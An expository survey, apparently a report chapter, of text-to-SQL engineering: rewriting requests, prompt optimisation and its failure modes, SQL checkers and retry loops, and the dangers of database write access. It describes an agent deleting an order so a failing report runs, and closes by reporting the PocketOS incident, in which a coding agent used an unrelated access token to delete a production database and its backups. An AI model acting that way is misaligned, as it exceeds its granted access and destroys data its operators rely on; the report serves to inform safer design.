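The method took about two and a half to three calls per request, and it still missed at least one reading for more than 60% of the ambiguous questions in AMBROSIA. In simulated conversations, it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognised the intended reading, but a real user might not.

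### Rewriting a request or adding a clause

Once the user has chosen an interpretation of their request, the pipeline has to pass that choice on. Many systems do this by rewriting the whole request. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst turns each follow-up into a self-contained question, and LangChain and LlamaIndex offer components that condense a conversation into one standalone question. A pipeline can instead leave the request unchanged and add the user's choice as a clause, such as "Include cancelled orders."

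Xu and colleagues compared these approaches on 363 readings from the SpecBridge sets, using all four models and the same SQL prompt throughout. When given the original request plus one clause, the models computed 80.7% of the readings correctly, about as many as when the request was specific from the start. Rewriting the request as one explicit reading lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Using LangChain's prompt to condense the request and the choice into a standalone question lowered it by 10.5 points.

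When a model computed a reading correctly from the original request but wrongly from the rewrite, the rewrite had dropped the user's choice in only 12% of cases. More often it had lost a formula, an output column or a join.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 85 BIRD questions, each followed by a sentence in which a simulated user settled a choice the question had left open. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol each answered every question, giving 170 question–model pairs. Adding the clause gave the right result in 58.2% of pairs, 18 more pairs than the standalone question (47.6%). The gap was largest for questions about ties.

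These results support adding a clause when a request is complete except for one open choice. They don't cover a follow-up such as "And in October?", which makes no sense without the earlier question, or a message in which the user takes back something they said.

### When the user changes the request

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, tested models on 514 simulated conversations in which the user withdrew or replaced part of the request after the model had written its first query. They extracted a "commitment set" from each query, which lists its filters, output columns, grouping, ordering and row limits. They counted a model as having noticed the change if at least one item in the first query's set was missing from the second's.

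By this measure, all 12 models detected the change in at least 94.9% of conversations, but the new query returned the right result in only about 45–55%. The first figure may overstate detection, because removing the wrong condition also counts. Ordinary SQL mistakes unrelated to the change of mind lower the second figure.

For ten of the 12 models, the hardest type of change was a user removing a condition, even though this left the simplest SQL to write. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to working out which earlier condition the user means. Suppose the shop's user first asks for November's customers without cancelled orders, then writes, "Actually, count everyone who ordered." The system has to drop the filter on cancelled orders and keep the one on dates. Adding the new sentence to the old request would give the generator two contradictory instructions.

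Models also carried earlier mistakes through the change. When the same change followed an ambiguous opening question, accuracy on the final query fell by 6 to 12 points, even though the correct final query was the same. In one example, two models correctly removed a date range but kept the wrong definition of a losing season from their first query. A rewriter that works only from its own previous rewrite can carry mistakes forward in the same way, so it should have access to everything the user has written.

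### Rewriting an agent's instructions

The other kind of prompt improvement usually happens between requests, although some retry loops also rewrite the user's prompt after a failed query. Researchers call it prompt optimisation. The usual loop has five steps:

1. The pipeline answers a set of training questions with known results.
2. A program collects the failures, together with what the agent received and produced.
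3. A model, called the optimiser, looks for patterns in the failures and writes new instructions.
4. The pipeline runs again with the new instructions, preferably on separate validation questions, and a program scores the results.
5. The loop keeps the new instructions if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the old ones. It then starts another round.

At the end, the builder scores the chosen instructions once on test questions that played no part in the loop.

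Prompt optimisers differ mainly in which prompts they keep. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAPO, an agent that revises one prompt at a time. It examines up to 15 of the worst failures in each round and restores the previous best prompt if the score falls, unless the drop looks like noise. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. A prompt with a lower average score can stay in the pool if it does best on some individual examples, so later rounds can build on it.

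Both approaches can produce substantial gains. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on held-out mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut the average response time by 30%. Part of the improvement came from instructions about answer format, which turned near misses into exact matches. This was one optimisation run, so it doesn't show how much the gain would vary between runs.

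ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of six public benchmarks while running the pipeline 2.5 to 7.8 times less often. The researchers, who work for the automation company UiPath, also tested it on business tasks. On a task that involved writing and running SQL, ReAPO with GPT-5 as the optimiser raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 70.7% to 77.1%. An optimiser that was given only the overall score did almost as well, reaching 76.5%.

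On the less familiar task of scheduling meetings, providing only the score, without details of the failures, lowered performance from 51.4% to 36.1%, while the full version of ReAPO raised it to 71.1%. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had learned enough about SQL in training not to need those details. A company database with undocumented conventions may be more like the scheduling task.

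In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an agent even more freedom, letting it choose what to test and when to stop. Its prompts scored higher than GEPA's on all four tasks, with the same number of calls to the model being improved. The gap was about one to two points on three of the tasks. On the fourth, a set of software tasks in a terminal, the original prompt scored 35.6%, GEPA's 42.2% and the agent's 53.3%.

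No method of rewriting prompts is reliably best. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared random search, a genetic algorithm and a team of diagnostic agents. All three improved on the original prompts by roughly 5 to 19 points, but each came first on a different benchmark.

### How optimisation goes wrong

The loop keeps whichever instructions score best on its validation questions, and some of their advantage is luck. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, examined 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt. Accuracy rose an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions but only 5.2 on new test questions. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation got worse on the test. In one of these, on questions about legal hearsay, accuracy rose 12 points on validation and fell 2 points on the test. There were only 25 validation questions, so the 12-point gain amounted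 to three more correct answers.

The problem becomes much worse if test questions enter the loop. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the optimiser test examples as feedback, the score was 95.3%, and 73.4% when they withheld them. Li and colleagues reduce a milder form of the risk by showing their agent only the overall validation score, not the individual validation answers.

Choosing prompts through live trials has the same bias. Zhu and colleagues ran eight rounds of live trials on a mental-health chatbot, each time replacing the current prompt with the best new one if it did better. Multiplying the measured gains together suggested that 29.4% more users returned the next day. After correcting for the tendency to pick lucky results, they estimated the gain at 13.2%.

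Instructions can also grow without limit, because each failure is a reason to add a rule and a loop that scores only accuracy doesn't reward deleting redundant ones. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an earlier study, PrefPO, which found that existing optimisers produced prompts up to 14.7 times their original length. The pipeline must process the longer text on every request. Growth is not inevitable. GEPA's final prompts were less than about a third the size of those from MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that adds many worked examples, and they scored higher.

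Perhaps the most troublesome failure is a fix that breaks cases the agent already handled. Suppose the shop's generator keeps counting rows when users ask about customers, and the optimiser adds the rule "Always count distinct customers." The rule corrects the answers about customers, but "How many orders did we receive in November?" now returns 2 instead of 3.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, define two measures for this in their optimiser, HAPO. Let S be the set of cases that the previous prompt solved and F the cases in S that the new prompt fails. Then

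retention = (|S| − |F|) / |S|

drift = 1 − retention

where |S| and |F| are the numbers of cases in each set. Suppose the old instructions solve 40 of 50 test questions. The new ones fix eight of the ten failures but break five of the solved cases. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, which looks like clear progress. Retention is 35/40, or 87.5%, so drift is 12.5%. HAPO stops optimising when drift passes 10%, so this change would trigger the limit despite the higher accuracy.

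HAPO had the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons with other methods, but Chen and colleagues report no drift measurements, so their results don't show how much the drift limit contributed. HAPO also measures drift only between each prompt and the one before it. If each of five successive revisions broke 5% of the originally solved cases that still worked, and no later revision repaired them, only 77% would still work, although drift never exceeded 5%. A builder should therefore also compare each version with a fixed early one.

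Mitra and Mahmud measured how much such changes can cancel out. On 49 hearsay questions, the optimised prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed eight answers and broke nine, so 17 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the number of correct answers fell by only one. In five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change. In the best case, a privacy task, GPT-4.1 Mini gained ten correct answers and lost none. Telling the optimiser which cases its last edit had fixed or broken reduced the number of changed answers by about 40% in one experiment but didn't improve test accuracy.

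An early mistake can also carry through every later round. In one of the UiPath tasks, ReAPO added an early instruction for an insurance-claims agent to return its answer as plain text instead of through the required submission tool. Every later revision kept that instruction, and the affected runs ended without an answer that could be scored. ReAPO still improved the agent from 57.3% to 80.2%, but GEPA, which could continue from a different candidate, reached 90.3%. ReAPO did better on a product-question task, where its prompts scored 8.9 points above the original and GEPA's scored 10.4 points below it.

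### Generic rules and requirements nobody scores

Adding sensible-sounding general advice to a prompt can also do damage. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B under five prompts: a plain baseline, the baseline with a short reminder to follow instructions, the baseline with generic rules added to the user's prompt, a fully "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written not to conflict with the task. Each of the three tasks had 30 cases. One task required the model to answer from supplied passages and cite them, and another required it to extract data in strict JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs.

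The generic rules cut Qwen's score on the passage task from 26 of 30 to 9, but raised its extraction score from 4 to 22. They also raised Llama's passage score slightly, from 19 to 22. Even the guidance designed to avoid conflicts lowered both models' passage scores, to 21 for Qwen and 16 for Llama, though it greatly improved their extraction scores.

The largest drop is too big for sample size alone to explain, but the smaller differences could be noise. The experiment shows that the same addition to a prompt can help one task and harm another, which matters in a pipeline where several agents may share a block of instructions. It doesn't show how current frontier models respond to generic rules, because both models are small and old, each case ran once per prompt, and the automatic checks looked only for citation marks and expected words.

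Rewriting a prompt can also improve the model's performance on the task while making it break a requirement that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim used three optimisers to improve prompts for questions that combine facts from several passages. The original prompt also required the model to return only JSON, cite its sources and keep the answer short. Exact-match accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but the share of responses with invalid citations rose by 11 to 42 percentage points.

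The cause was output length. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON, and the 200-token limit cut off between 14% and 47% of responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, all responses were complete, the citation problem disappeared and accuracy rose further, to between 55% and 64%. Many responses still began with reasoning, so a program that expected only JSON would have rejected them. The text of the requirements had survived in 61 of 63 cases, so reading the new prompts would probably not have revealed the problem. In a text-to-SQL pipeline, a sentence before the query could break the next step in the same way.

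Good instructions may also stop working when the data change. *PromptOps* (2026) tested optimised prompts for model judges, which grade other models' outputs, on a stream of 500 cases that shifted partway through. The prompts optimised with GEPA had 46% lower error than the original prompt just before the shift, but 9% higher error just after it. Their error was still about 10% higher after the first round of re-optimisation. They did not beat the original prompt again until the last part of the stream, when their error was 27% lower.

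### Checks on both kinds of rewrite

The simplest safeguard for a rewritten question is to pass the original along with it to every agent that has to judge meaning, as the crash-data pipeline does for its generator. The trace should also store both, so that someone investigating a wrong answer can see whether the rewrite changed the question's meaning.

A separate check can compare the meanings of the original and rewritten questions. *MEM-SQL* (2026), which concerns reusing stored queries, lists what a rephrased question must preserve: the entities, filters, values, level of detail, output columns, ordering, row limit and treatment of ties. A model can check each rewrite against this list. For the shop's question, it should flag a change from customers to orders or a missing month.

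Another approach is to generate SQL from both versions and compare the queries. If the original gives 2 and the rewrite gives 3, the pipeline should investigate before answering. Matching results are weaker evidence, since different queries can return the same result by chance. Comparing commitment sets, as Liu and colleagues do, can reveal a lost filter or output column even when the results match. But their sets don't list joins, which were among the details rewrites lost most often in tests by Xu and colleagues. If the rewriter chooses one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so, both comparisons will also miss it when the SQL generator reads the original the same way. The rewriter should therefore list any such choices, and the pipeline should show that list with the answer.

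Builders should record the exact text of each version of the standing instructions, the model version it ran on and its test results. Each trace should identify the version of the instructions in use. Without the model version, a builder can't tell whether a new prompt or a change by the provider caused a difference in results. That uncertainty remains for the Chicago system's copied numbers.

Before releasing new instructions, the builder should rerun the cases that the old ones solved and count the fixes and breakages separately. Commey suggests a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. The tests should include format requirements and use the same output limit as the live system. Running the old instructions twice shows how many answers change by chance. Han and Kim found that at most 0.7% of cases changed this way for any requirement, but other models and tasks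 may vary more.

A rule that forbids any net loss can be too strict. When Han and Kim applied one to every unscored requirement, it rejected all 21 optimised prompts for the multi-passage questions, and the whole accuracy gain was lost. In three runs, even the original prompt failed the rule when compared with an earlier run of itself. A builder can instead allow a small net loss overall but none on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The shop's set should include questions that count customers and questions that count orders, so that a new rule for one can't break the other unnoticed.

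## Checking and repairing the SQL

An SQL checker receives a newly generated query and decides whether to accept it, repair it or send it back. Software can easily test whether a query runs, but it is much harder to tell whether the query answers the question. A checker that tries to improve every query will break some that were correct.

### What each layer can detect

Builders usually start with the checks that need the least computation. For each layer of checks, the table gives an example of a fault that the layer could catch in a query on the shop's orders table.

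| Layer | What it examines | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Grammar | A missing bracket |
| Schema lookup | Names of tables and columns | A filter on `order_day`, which doesn't exist |
| Dry run with EXPLAIN | Whether the database can plan the query | A call to `YEAR()`, a function PostgreSQL lacks |
| Execution | Errors that depend on the data | Division by the number of October orders, which is zero |
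| Inspection by a model | Whether the query or its result fits the question | Counting orders instead of customers |

The three queries that return 3, 2 and 1 for "How many customers ordered last month?" all pass the first four layers. A model that reviews the SQL might detect that the first query counts orders instead of customers. No checker can determine which of the other two is intended, but it can report the ambiguity.

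Some systems add rules between execution and the model. *PV-SQL* (2026) uses EXPLAIN, runs the query, and then applies rules that connect phrases in the question with what the SQL should contain. Such a rule could require DISTINCT whenever someone asks how many customers there are, but a person has to think of it first. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that flags any filter value that the column doesn't contain. Suppose the generator tries to exclude cancelled orders but spells the status "canceled". The filter removes nothing, and the query returns 2 instead of 1 without any error. The rule would catch this, but it would also flag a legitimate question about a customer who has never ordered.

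These automatic checks miss nearly all wrong queries. Hong and colleagues found that execution errors revealed only 3% of the wrong queries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for BIRD's development questions. Adding fixed rules raised this to 6.5%. Neither method flagged a correct query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *NL2SQL-BUGs* that 658 of 667 wrong BIRD queries from CodeS, an older text-to-SQL model, ran without error.

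Returning rows is poor evidence that a query is correct. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, scored several signals by the probability that each ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 800 BIRD questions, whether a query ran and returned rows scored 0.500.

### The retry loop

When a check fails, most pipelines send the query back to a model with an explanation. Ijaz (2026), in *SQL Query Engine*, sets out a typical loop for PostgreSQL:

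1. The program runs the query through a read-only connection.
2. If the query runs without error and returns at least one row, the program accepts it immediately.
3. Otherwise, the program compares this attempt with the best one so far and keeps the better of the two.
4. A model receives the schema description, the user's prompt, the query and any error details. It returns a diagnosis, a corrected query and possibly a modified prompt.
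5. The program goes back to step 1 with the new query and prompt. If it runs out of attempts, it returns the best one.

The error details include PostgreSQL's standard error code, its message and any hint. In one example, a query refers to a column called order_date, and the database returns code 42703 (undefined column) with a hint suggesting orders.order_timestamp. The model can often fix such a mistake without working out what else might be wrong.

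The model also judges whether the query is valid, but the program ignores its verdict. Such verdicts can be unreliable. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries, accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet the model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the results.

Letting the model modify the prompt is riskier. If the user asks about "orders last month" and the date column is called transaction_timestamp, the model can add that name to the prompt. But the modified prompt replaces the old one in later attempts, so any change in meaning carries over. Ijaz doesn't measure how often this happens.

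Ijaz tested the loop with five models on 75 questions about three artificial databases and 437 questions from BIRD. The table compares accuracy without the loop to accuracy with up to five repair attempts. A regression is a question that the system answered correctly without the loop but wrongly with it.

| Model | Artificial databases: accuracy (%) | Regressions | BIRD: accuracy (%) | Regressions |
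|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3 → 53.3 | 0 | 43.5 → 43.2 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 → 54.7 | 2 | 43.7 → 46.5 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 → 48.0 | 4 | 44.4 → 49.0 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.0 → 57.3 | 0 | 37.1 → 40.5 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.0 → 46.7 | 6 | 40.7 → 39.4 | 17 |

The loop fixed some answers and broke others, so the net changes understate how many answers changed. GPT-OSS-120B's net gain of 20 correct answers on BIRD came from about 39 wrong answers that became right and 19 right ones that became wrong. With one repair attempt, four of the five models did worse on BIRD than with none. The loop also raised GPT-OSS-120B's average response time on BIRD from 5.1 to 8.7 seconds, and Qwen3-32B's from 7.2 to 36.0.

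### What early acceptance costs

A loop that accepts any query that returns rows avoids needlessly revising correct ones, but it also never rechecks wrong ones. It would accept whichever of the shop's three queries the generator wrote first.

Counts are a particular problem because a simple COUNT query returns one row even when the count is zero. If the generator searched for orders in November 2025 instead of November 2026, the shop's query would return a row containing 0, and the loop would accept it. A check for empty results also needs to treat a lone zero or missing value as a possible sign of error.

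The opposite mistake happens when the right answer is an empty table. If a user asks which customers ordered in October, the correct query returns no rows, so the loop sends it back to the model for correction. If the model removes the date filter, the new query returns Ana, Ben and Cara, and the program accepts that wrong answer. Keeping the best attempt doesn't prevent this, because step 2 accepts the new query before the program compares it with the old one.

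Ijaz attributes the regressions to correct queries that returned empty results. Variation between runs may also explain some of them, if the versions with and without the loop were run separately. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that the final SQL differed between runs for 3.5% to 38.9% of the queries that needed no repair, depending on the model. For one small Qwen model, accuracy was 3.91 points higher in the run with self-correction, but repairs within that run accounted for only 2.28 of those points.

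The same incentive to return something affects how researchers count successful repairs. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) tests LAST-CQ, a system that writes queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. LAST-CQ checks each query with EXPLAIN, then requests a single row from the database. If both steps succeed, it accepts the query without calling another model. If the query returns nothing, it gives the model a fixed list of six suggestions, such as ignoring capitalization or matching part of a name.

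Across six models and 2,471 questions, 1,917 first attempts failed. LAST-CQ recovered an average of 91.7% of each model's failures, counting a failure as recovered if the final query returned something. Only 20.9% of the corrected queries returned exactly the reference result. For 230 of the 1,917 failures, the reference result was empty, so returning any rows was a mistake.

Exact matching can be too strict, since a useful answer may include an extra column. A model judge rated 83.3% of the recovered results at least partly correct, but that figure is probably too high. On 122 corrected queries that one of the researchers also labelled, the judge accepted 74.6% and the researcher accepted 65.6%.

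LAST-CQ's experiments support using simple error messages. Replacing model-written advice with the database's raw error text lowered the exact-match rate only from 20.9% to 19.9%. Most of the benefit came from detecting the failure and trying again. Using a similar budget to generate three queries and take the first that returned rows scored about 11% lower on the main metric than generating one query, for the two models tested. That metric measures overlap between result texts, not accuracy.

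### Asking a model to judge

A model-based check can reject a query even if the query returns rows. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) describes such a check in ReCAPAgent-SQL, a system with separate agents for planning, retrieval, criticism and repair. Its ValidatorAgent receives the question and a summary of the result: the column names, the number of empty values in each column, the row count and the first three rows. It returns structured output stating whether the result is valid, whether it is empty, which columns are unnecessary and what to fix. The system continues until the result is valid and not empty, or until it reaches a step limit.

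This validator can spot an unnecessary column or a result with too many blanks. But its prompt doesn't include the SQL, so it would have little reason to reject the shop's first result, 3. A separate agent in the same system reviews the SQL before execution and could notice the missing DISTINCT.

Replacing a simpler agent with ReCAPAgent-SQL raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 6% to 31% and Grok-3-beta's from 23% to 29% on the first 100 questions of Spider 2.0-Lite, a benchmark built on large business databases. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the validator contributed.

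Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the judging step. They collected 2,018 BIRD queries written by three text-to-SQL systems, of which 999 ran but had the wrong meaning. Two doctoral students labelled the errors, and a third expert settled disagreements. Six models then judged whether each query was right, and their accuracy averaged about 75%.

| Model | Wrong queries caught (%) | Right queries rejected (%) |
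|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.3 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.7 | 37.7 |

As with input validators, the share of rejections that are correct depends on how often queries are wrong. If one query in ten were wrong, only 23% of GPT-4o's rejections and 35% of Gemini's would be correct.

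The models were especially bad at identifying the kind of fault in the shop's first query, a missing or unnecessary DISTINCT. GPT-4o identified it in 7% of the queries that had it, and no other model did so in more than 5%. The models identified 58–83% of wrong sort directions. A model could reject a query without naming the right fault, so these figures understate how often the models would stop a faulty query.

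Richardson later found the same weakness in an experiment. GPT-4o judged queries written by GPT-4o-mini. It saw the question, schema and SQL, but not the query's result. Its score for ranking correct queries above incorrect ones was 0.770 overall and 0.813 on questions involving arithmetic, but only 0.639 when the reference query used DISTINCT. On questions that required grouping, it did slightly worse than measuring how often eight generated samples agreed.

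Combining judges from different companies helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.776 alone and 0.822 when combined with GPT-4o, because the two often made different mistakes. The combined score was also well calibrated. When Richardson used all the signals together to decide which questions to answer, the system answered 27% of them, and 24% of those answers were wrong. The generator was right only 45% of the time before this selection, so a stronger generator should let the system answer more questions at the same error rate.

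Another option is to train a dedicated judge. Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise 12 types of SQL error. Combined with their fixed rules, the model caught 76% of GPT-4o's wrong BIRD queries, and 80% of the flags were correct. When GPT-4o was prompted to review and correct its own SQL, it caught 30%, and 62% of its flags were correct. But a trained judge may do worse on unfamiliar schemas. Richardson's trained judges scored 0.77–0.80 on databases represented in their training data and about 0.66–0.67 on new ones, where an untrained GPT-4o judge scored 0.71.

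Most of these judges are old models by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may catch more errors. But current generators also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors left for a judge to find are less obvious. When Richardson replaced the generator with the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini's score as a judge fell from 0.724 to 0.677.

### When a checking step helps

SQL correctors sometimes break correct queries, so *MIRA* (2026) includes preserving correct queries in its definition of SQL correction. A builder needs to know whether a corrector's repairs outweigh the damage it does.

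Let p be the share of queries that are right before the check. Let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong queries that the check makes right, and h the harm rate, the share of right queries that it makes wrong. The queries that are right afterwards are the right ones that survived, p(1 − h), plus the wrong ones that the check repaired, (1 − p)r:

accuracy afterwards = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

The change in accuracy is (1 − p)r − ph. This is positive only when (1 − p)r > ph, which rearranges to

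p < r / (r + h)

Suppose a checker repairs 30% of wrong queries and breaks 5% of right ones. It raises accuracy only if the generator's accuracy is below 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%. A generator with 60% accuracy improves to 69%, but one with 90% accuracy falls to 88.5%. The more accurate generator produces more right queries for the checker to break and fewer wrong ones for it to repair.

The table shows how much the two rates vary in published results. It includes experiments from *MAGIC*, in which Askari, Poelitz and Tang (2025) gave GPT-4 different written guidelines for correcting queries from DIN-SQL, an earlier text-to-SQL system. They applied each guideline once to all queries and once only to those known to be wrong. If the repair rate was the same both times, the harm rate follows from the difference in accuracy. The other rates are calculated from the published accuracies and the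 counts of detected errors, repairs or regressions. All figures are percentages on BIRD questions.

| Correction step | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Harm rate | Limit | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction prompt (Hong and colleagues) | 55.9 | 23.9 | 14.7 | 62 | 58.2 |
| ErrorLLM (Hong and colleagues) | 55.9 | 41.1 | 13.9 | 75 | 66.2 |
| Model-written guideline (Askari and colleagues) | 56.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 85 | 58.6 |
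| DIN-SQL's guideline (Askari and colleagues) | 56.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 45 | 55.8 |
| MAC-SQL's guideline (Askari and colleagues) | 56.5 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 1 | 46.1 |
| Retry loop, GPT-OSS-120B (Ijaz) | 44.4 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 62 | 49.0 |
| Retry loop, GPT-OSS-20B (Ijaz) | 43.5 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 42 | 43.2 |

The model-written guideline repaired far fewer queries than the self-correction prompt, but its limit is higher because it broke so few correct ones. ErrorLLM broke almost as many correct queries as the self-correction prompt, and its advantage came from repairing more wrong ones. MAC-SQL's guideline was written for queries that had failed with an error, and the large loss came from applying it to every query.

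A checker's limit can change with the generator, because both rates can. Hong and colleagues applied the same self-correction prompt to queries from OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system with 71.4% accuracy. At the rates in the table, accuracy would have fallen to 67.7%, but it fell to 61.3%, so the prompt must have repaired fewer queries, broken more, or both. ErrorLLM raised OpenSearch-SQL's accuracy to 72.3%, a gain of less than one point, compared with more than ten on GPT-4o's queries.

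The rule also explains when early acceptance makes sense. A query that fails with an error can't be right, so p is zero for that group and any successful repair is a gain. For queries that return rows, p is close to the generator's overall accuracy, so the checker has to be much more careful. For empty results, p is in between, depending on how often users ask questions whose correct answer is "none". A builder can therefore repair errors automatically, ask a model whether an empty result is plausible, and revise other queries only with strong evidence against them.

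Having a model revise only the queries that fail or return nothing is safe but improves accuracy little when the generator is good. Yang, Chang and Chen tested this in a simpler pipeline. Accuracy on BIRD rose by 2.3 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Two designs try to lower the harm rate for the remaining queries. In *DeepEye-SQL* (2025), a series of fixed programs checks the query, and a model revises it only when one of them reports a specific fault. In *SQLens* (2025), one model revises the query, and another compares the original with the final revision and chooses the one that better fits the question. This comparison can catch a bad revision, but it again depends on how well a model judges meaning.

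To find out whether a checker helps, a builder should save the query before and after each time the checker intervenes, and score both versions against the reference. This gives the repair and harm rates from a single run, without counting queries that changed only because the generator ran again. The builder should measure both rates again after replacing the generator, since a checker that improved the old generator's queries may make the new one's worse.

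## Running statements on the database

Like the agents discussed so far, the database agent can produce a wrong answer, but it can also cause lasting damage because it connects to the database with all the rights of the account it uses. SELECT only reads data, while INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes them, DELETE removes them, TRUNCATE empties a whole table and DROP removes the table itself.

A program can group database statements into a transaction and undo them with the ROLLBACK command, but only until it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. By default, most databases commit each statement immediately. After a commit, recovery depends on backups or special features of the database.

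A pipeline that only answers questions can use a read-only account, as the Chicago system does. The risk is greater when the same agents also correct records, clean up test data or free disk space.

### Valid statements that cause damage

Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to delete Ben's cancelled order. The right statement is:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ben' AND status = 'cancelled'`

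If the agent leaves out the status condition, the statement deletes all of Ben's orders, and if it leaves out the whole WHERE clause, the statement deletes everyone's. Both versions are valid SQL, so they would pass a syntax check and a dry run. A more careful agent opens a transaction, runs the statement, compares the number of deleted rows with the number it expected, and commits only if they match.

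An agent can also run a correct statement in the wrong environment. Companies usually keep test data in a separate "staging" environment, where tables often have the same names as in the live "production" environment. Emptying the orders table may be routine in staging but disastrous in production, and the two statements can differ only in a prefix or the connection they use.

Deletion can also look like a repair. If a shop's nightly revenue report fails because one order has a negative total, deleting that order makes the report run again. An agent that checks only whether the report runs will treat the task as done, but the shop may have lost its record of a refund.

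A read-only account prevents all of these mistakes, but it doesn't prevent runaway queries. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million. The database may have to consider up to 900 trillion pairs of rows. Limiting the number of rows returned doesn't help much, because the database can do most of the work before it returns the first one. A time limit, such as the crash-data pipeline's 30 seconds, stops the query but also stops legitimate long analyses.

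An agent can also exhaust resources by running many queries that each use few. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a defect rate calculated in both SQL and Python, with matching results. Many databases drop the remainder when they divide whole numbers, so 37/1000 can give 0 in SQL but 0.037 in Python. An agent that doesn't identify the cause can keep rerunning the calculation. The pipeline therefore needs a limit on each request as well as on each query.

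### Rules the database doesn't enforce

Most databases can enforce a few kinds of rules about their contents, called constraints. A constraint can require that a column is not empty, that a value is unique within its table, or that an order refers to an existing customer. The application's code usually enforces other rules that span several rows or tables, and an agent that sends SQL straight to the database bypasses that code.

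Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested whether models follow rules that a database's schema doesn't state. Their database of students, instructors and course content had six such rules. One limited each instructor to five advisees, and another required email addresses to be unique across the separate student and instructor tables. For each rule, the researchers described one specific change, and two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each made five separate attempts at the SQL. In all 60 trials, the SQL contained no check for the rule and would have broken it.

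The researchers then repeated the trials with all six rules in the prompt. In 40 of the 60 trials, the model added a condition so that the statement would do nothing if the change broke the rule. This can protect the data, but the database reports no error, so an agent that doesn't check the number of changed rows may report success. In 15 trials, the SQL checked the rule and raised an error if the change would break it. Four responses still had no check, and one was empty.

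A check that looks correct can still fail when two agents write at once. Suppose an instructor may have at most five advisees and already has four. Two agents count them at the same moment, and each adds a student, which makes six. PostgreSQL can prevent this by making transactions behave as if they ran one after another, but only one of the 60 responses used that setting with the retries it requires. Other responses locked whole tables, and one locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row.

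Kalumin and Deshpande inspected the SQL instead of running it, and both models now have successors. But better models would not solve the first problem, because no model can reliably follow a rule that appears in neither the schema nor the prompt.

The remedy is to enforce the rule in the database, where it applies to every program that writes data. The researchers built a PostgreSQL extension that keeps a compact record for each rule, such as the number of advisees per instructor, and updates it in the same transaction as the data. Two transactions that affect the same instructor have to take turns, so they can't both add a fifth advisee. Writes were only a little slower than with no enforcement. With 256 simultaneous clients, the extension performed up to 2.41 times as well as the best existing method that enforced the rules correctly.

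It is still a prototype, with hand-written code for each kind of rule it supports. Constraints also block legitimate exceptions. If a department wants one instructor to take a sixth advisee, someone with the right to change the rule has to change it first.

### The PocketOS deletion

In the best-known recent case, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

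The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a Railway access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also be used to delete volumes. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

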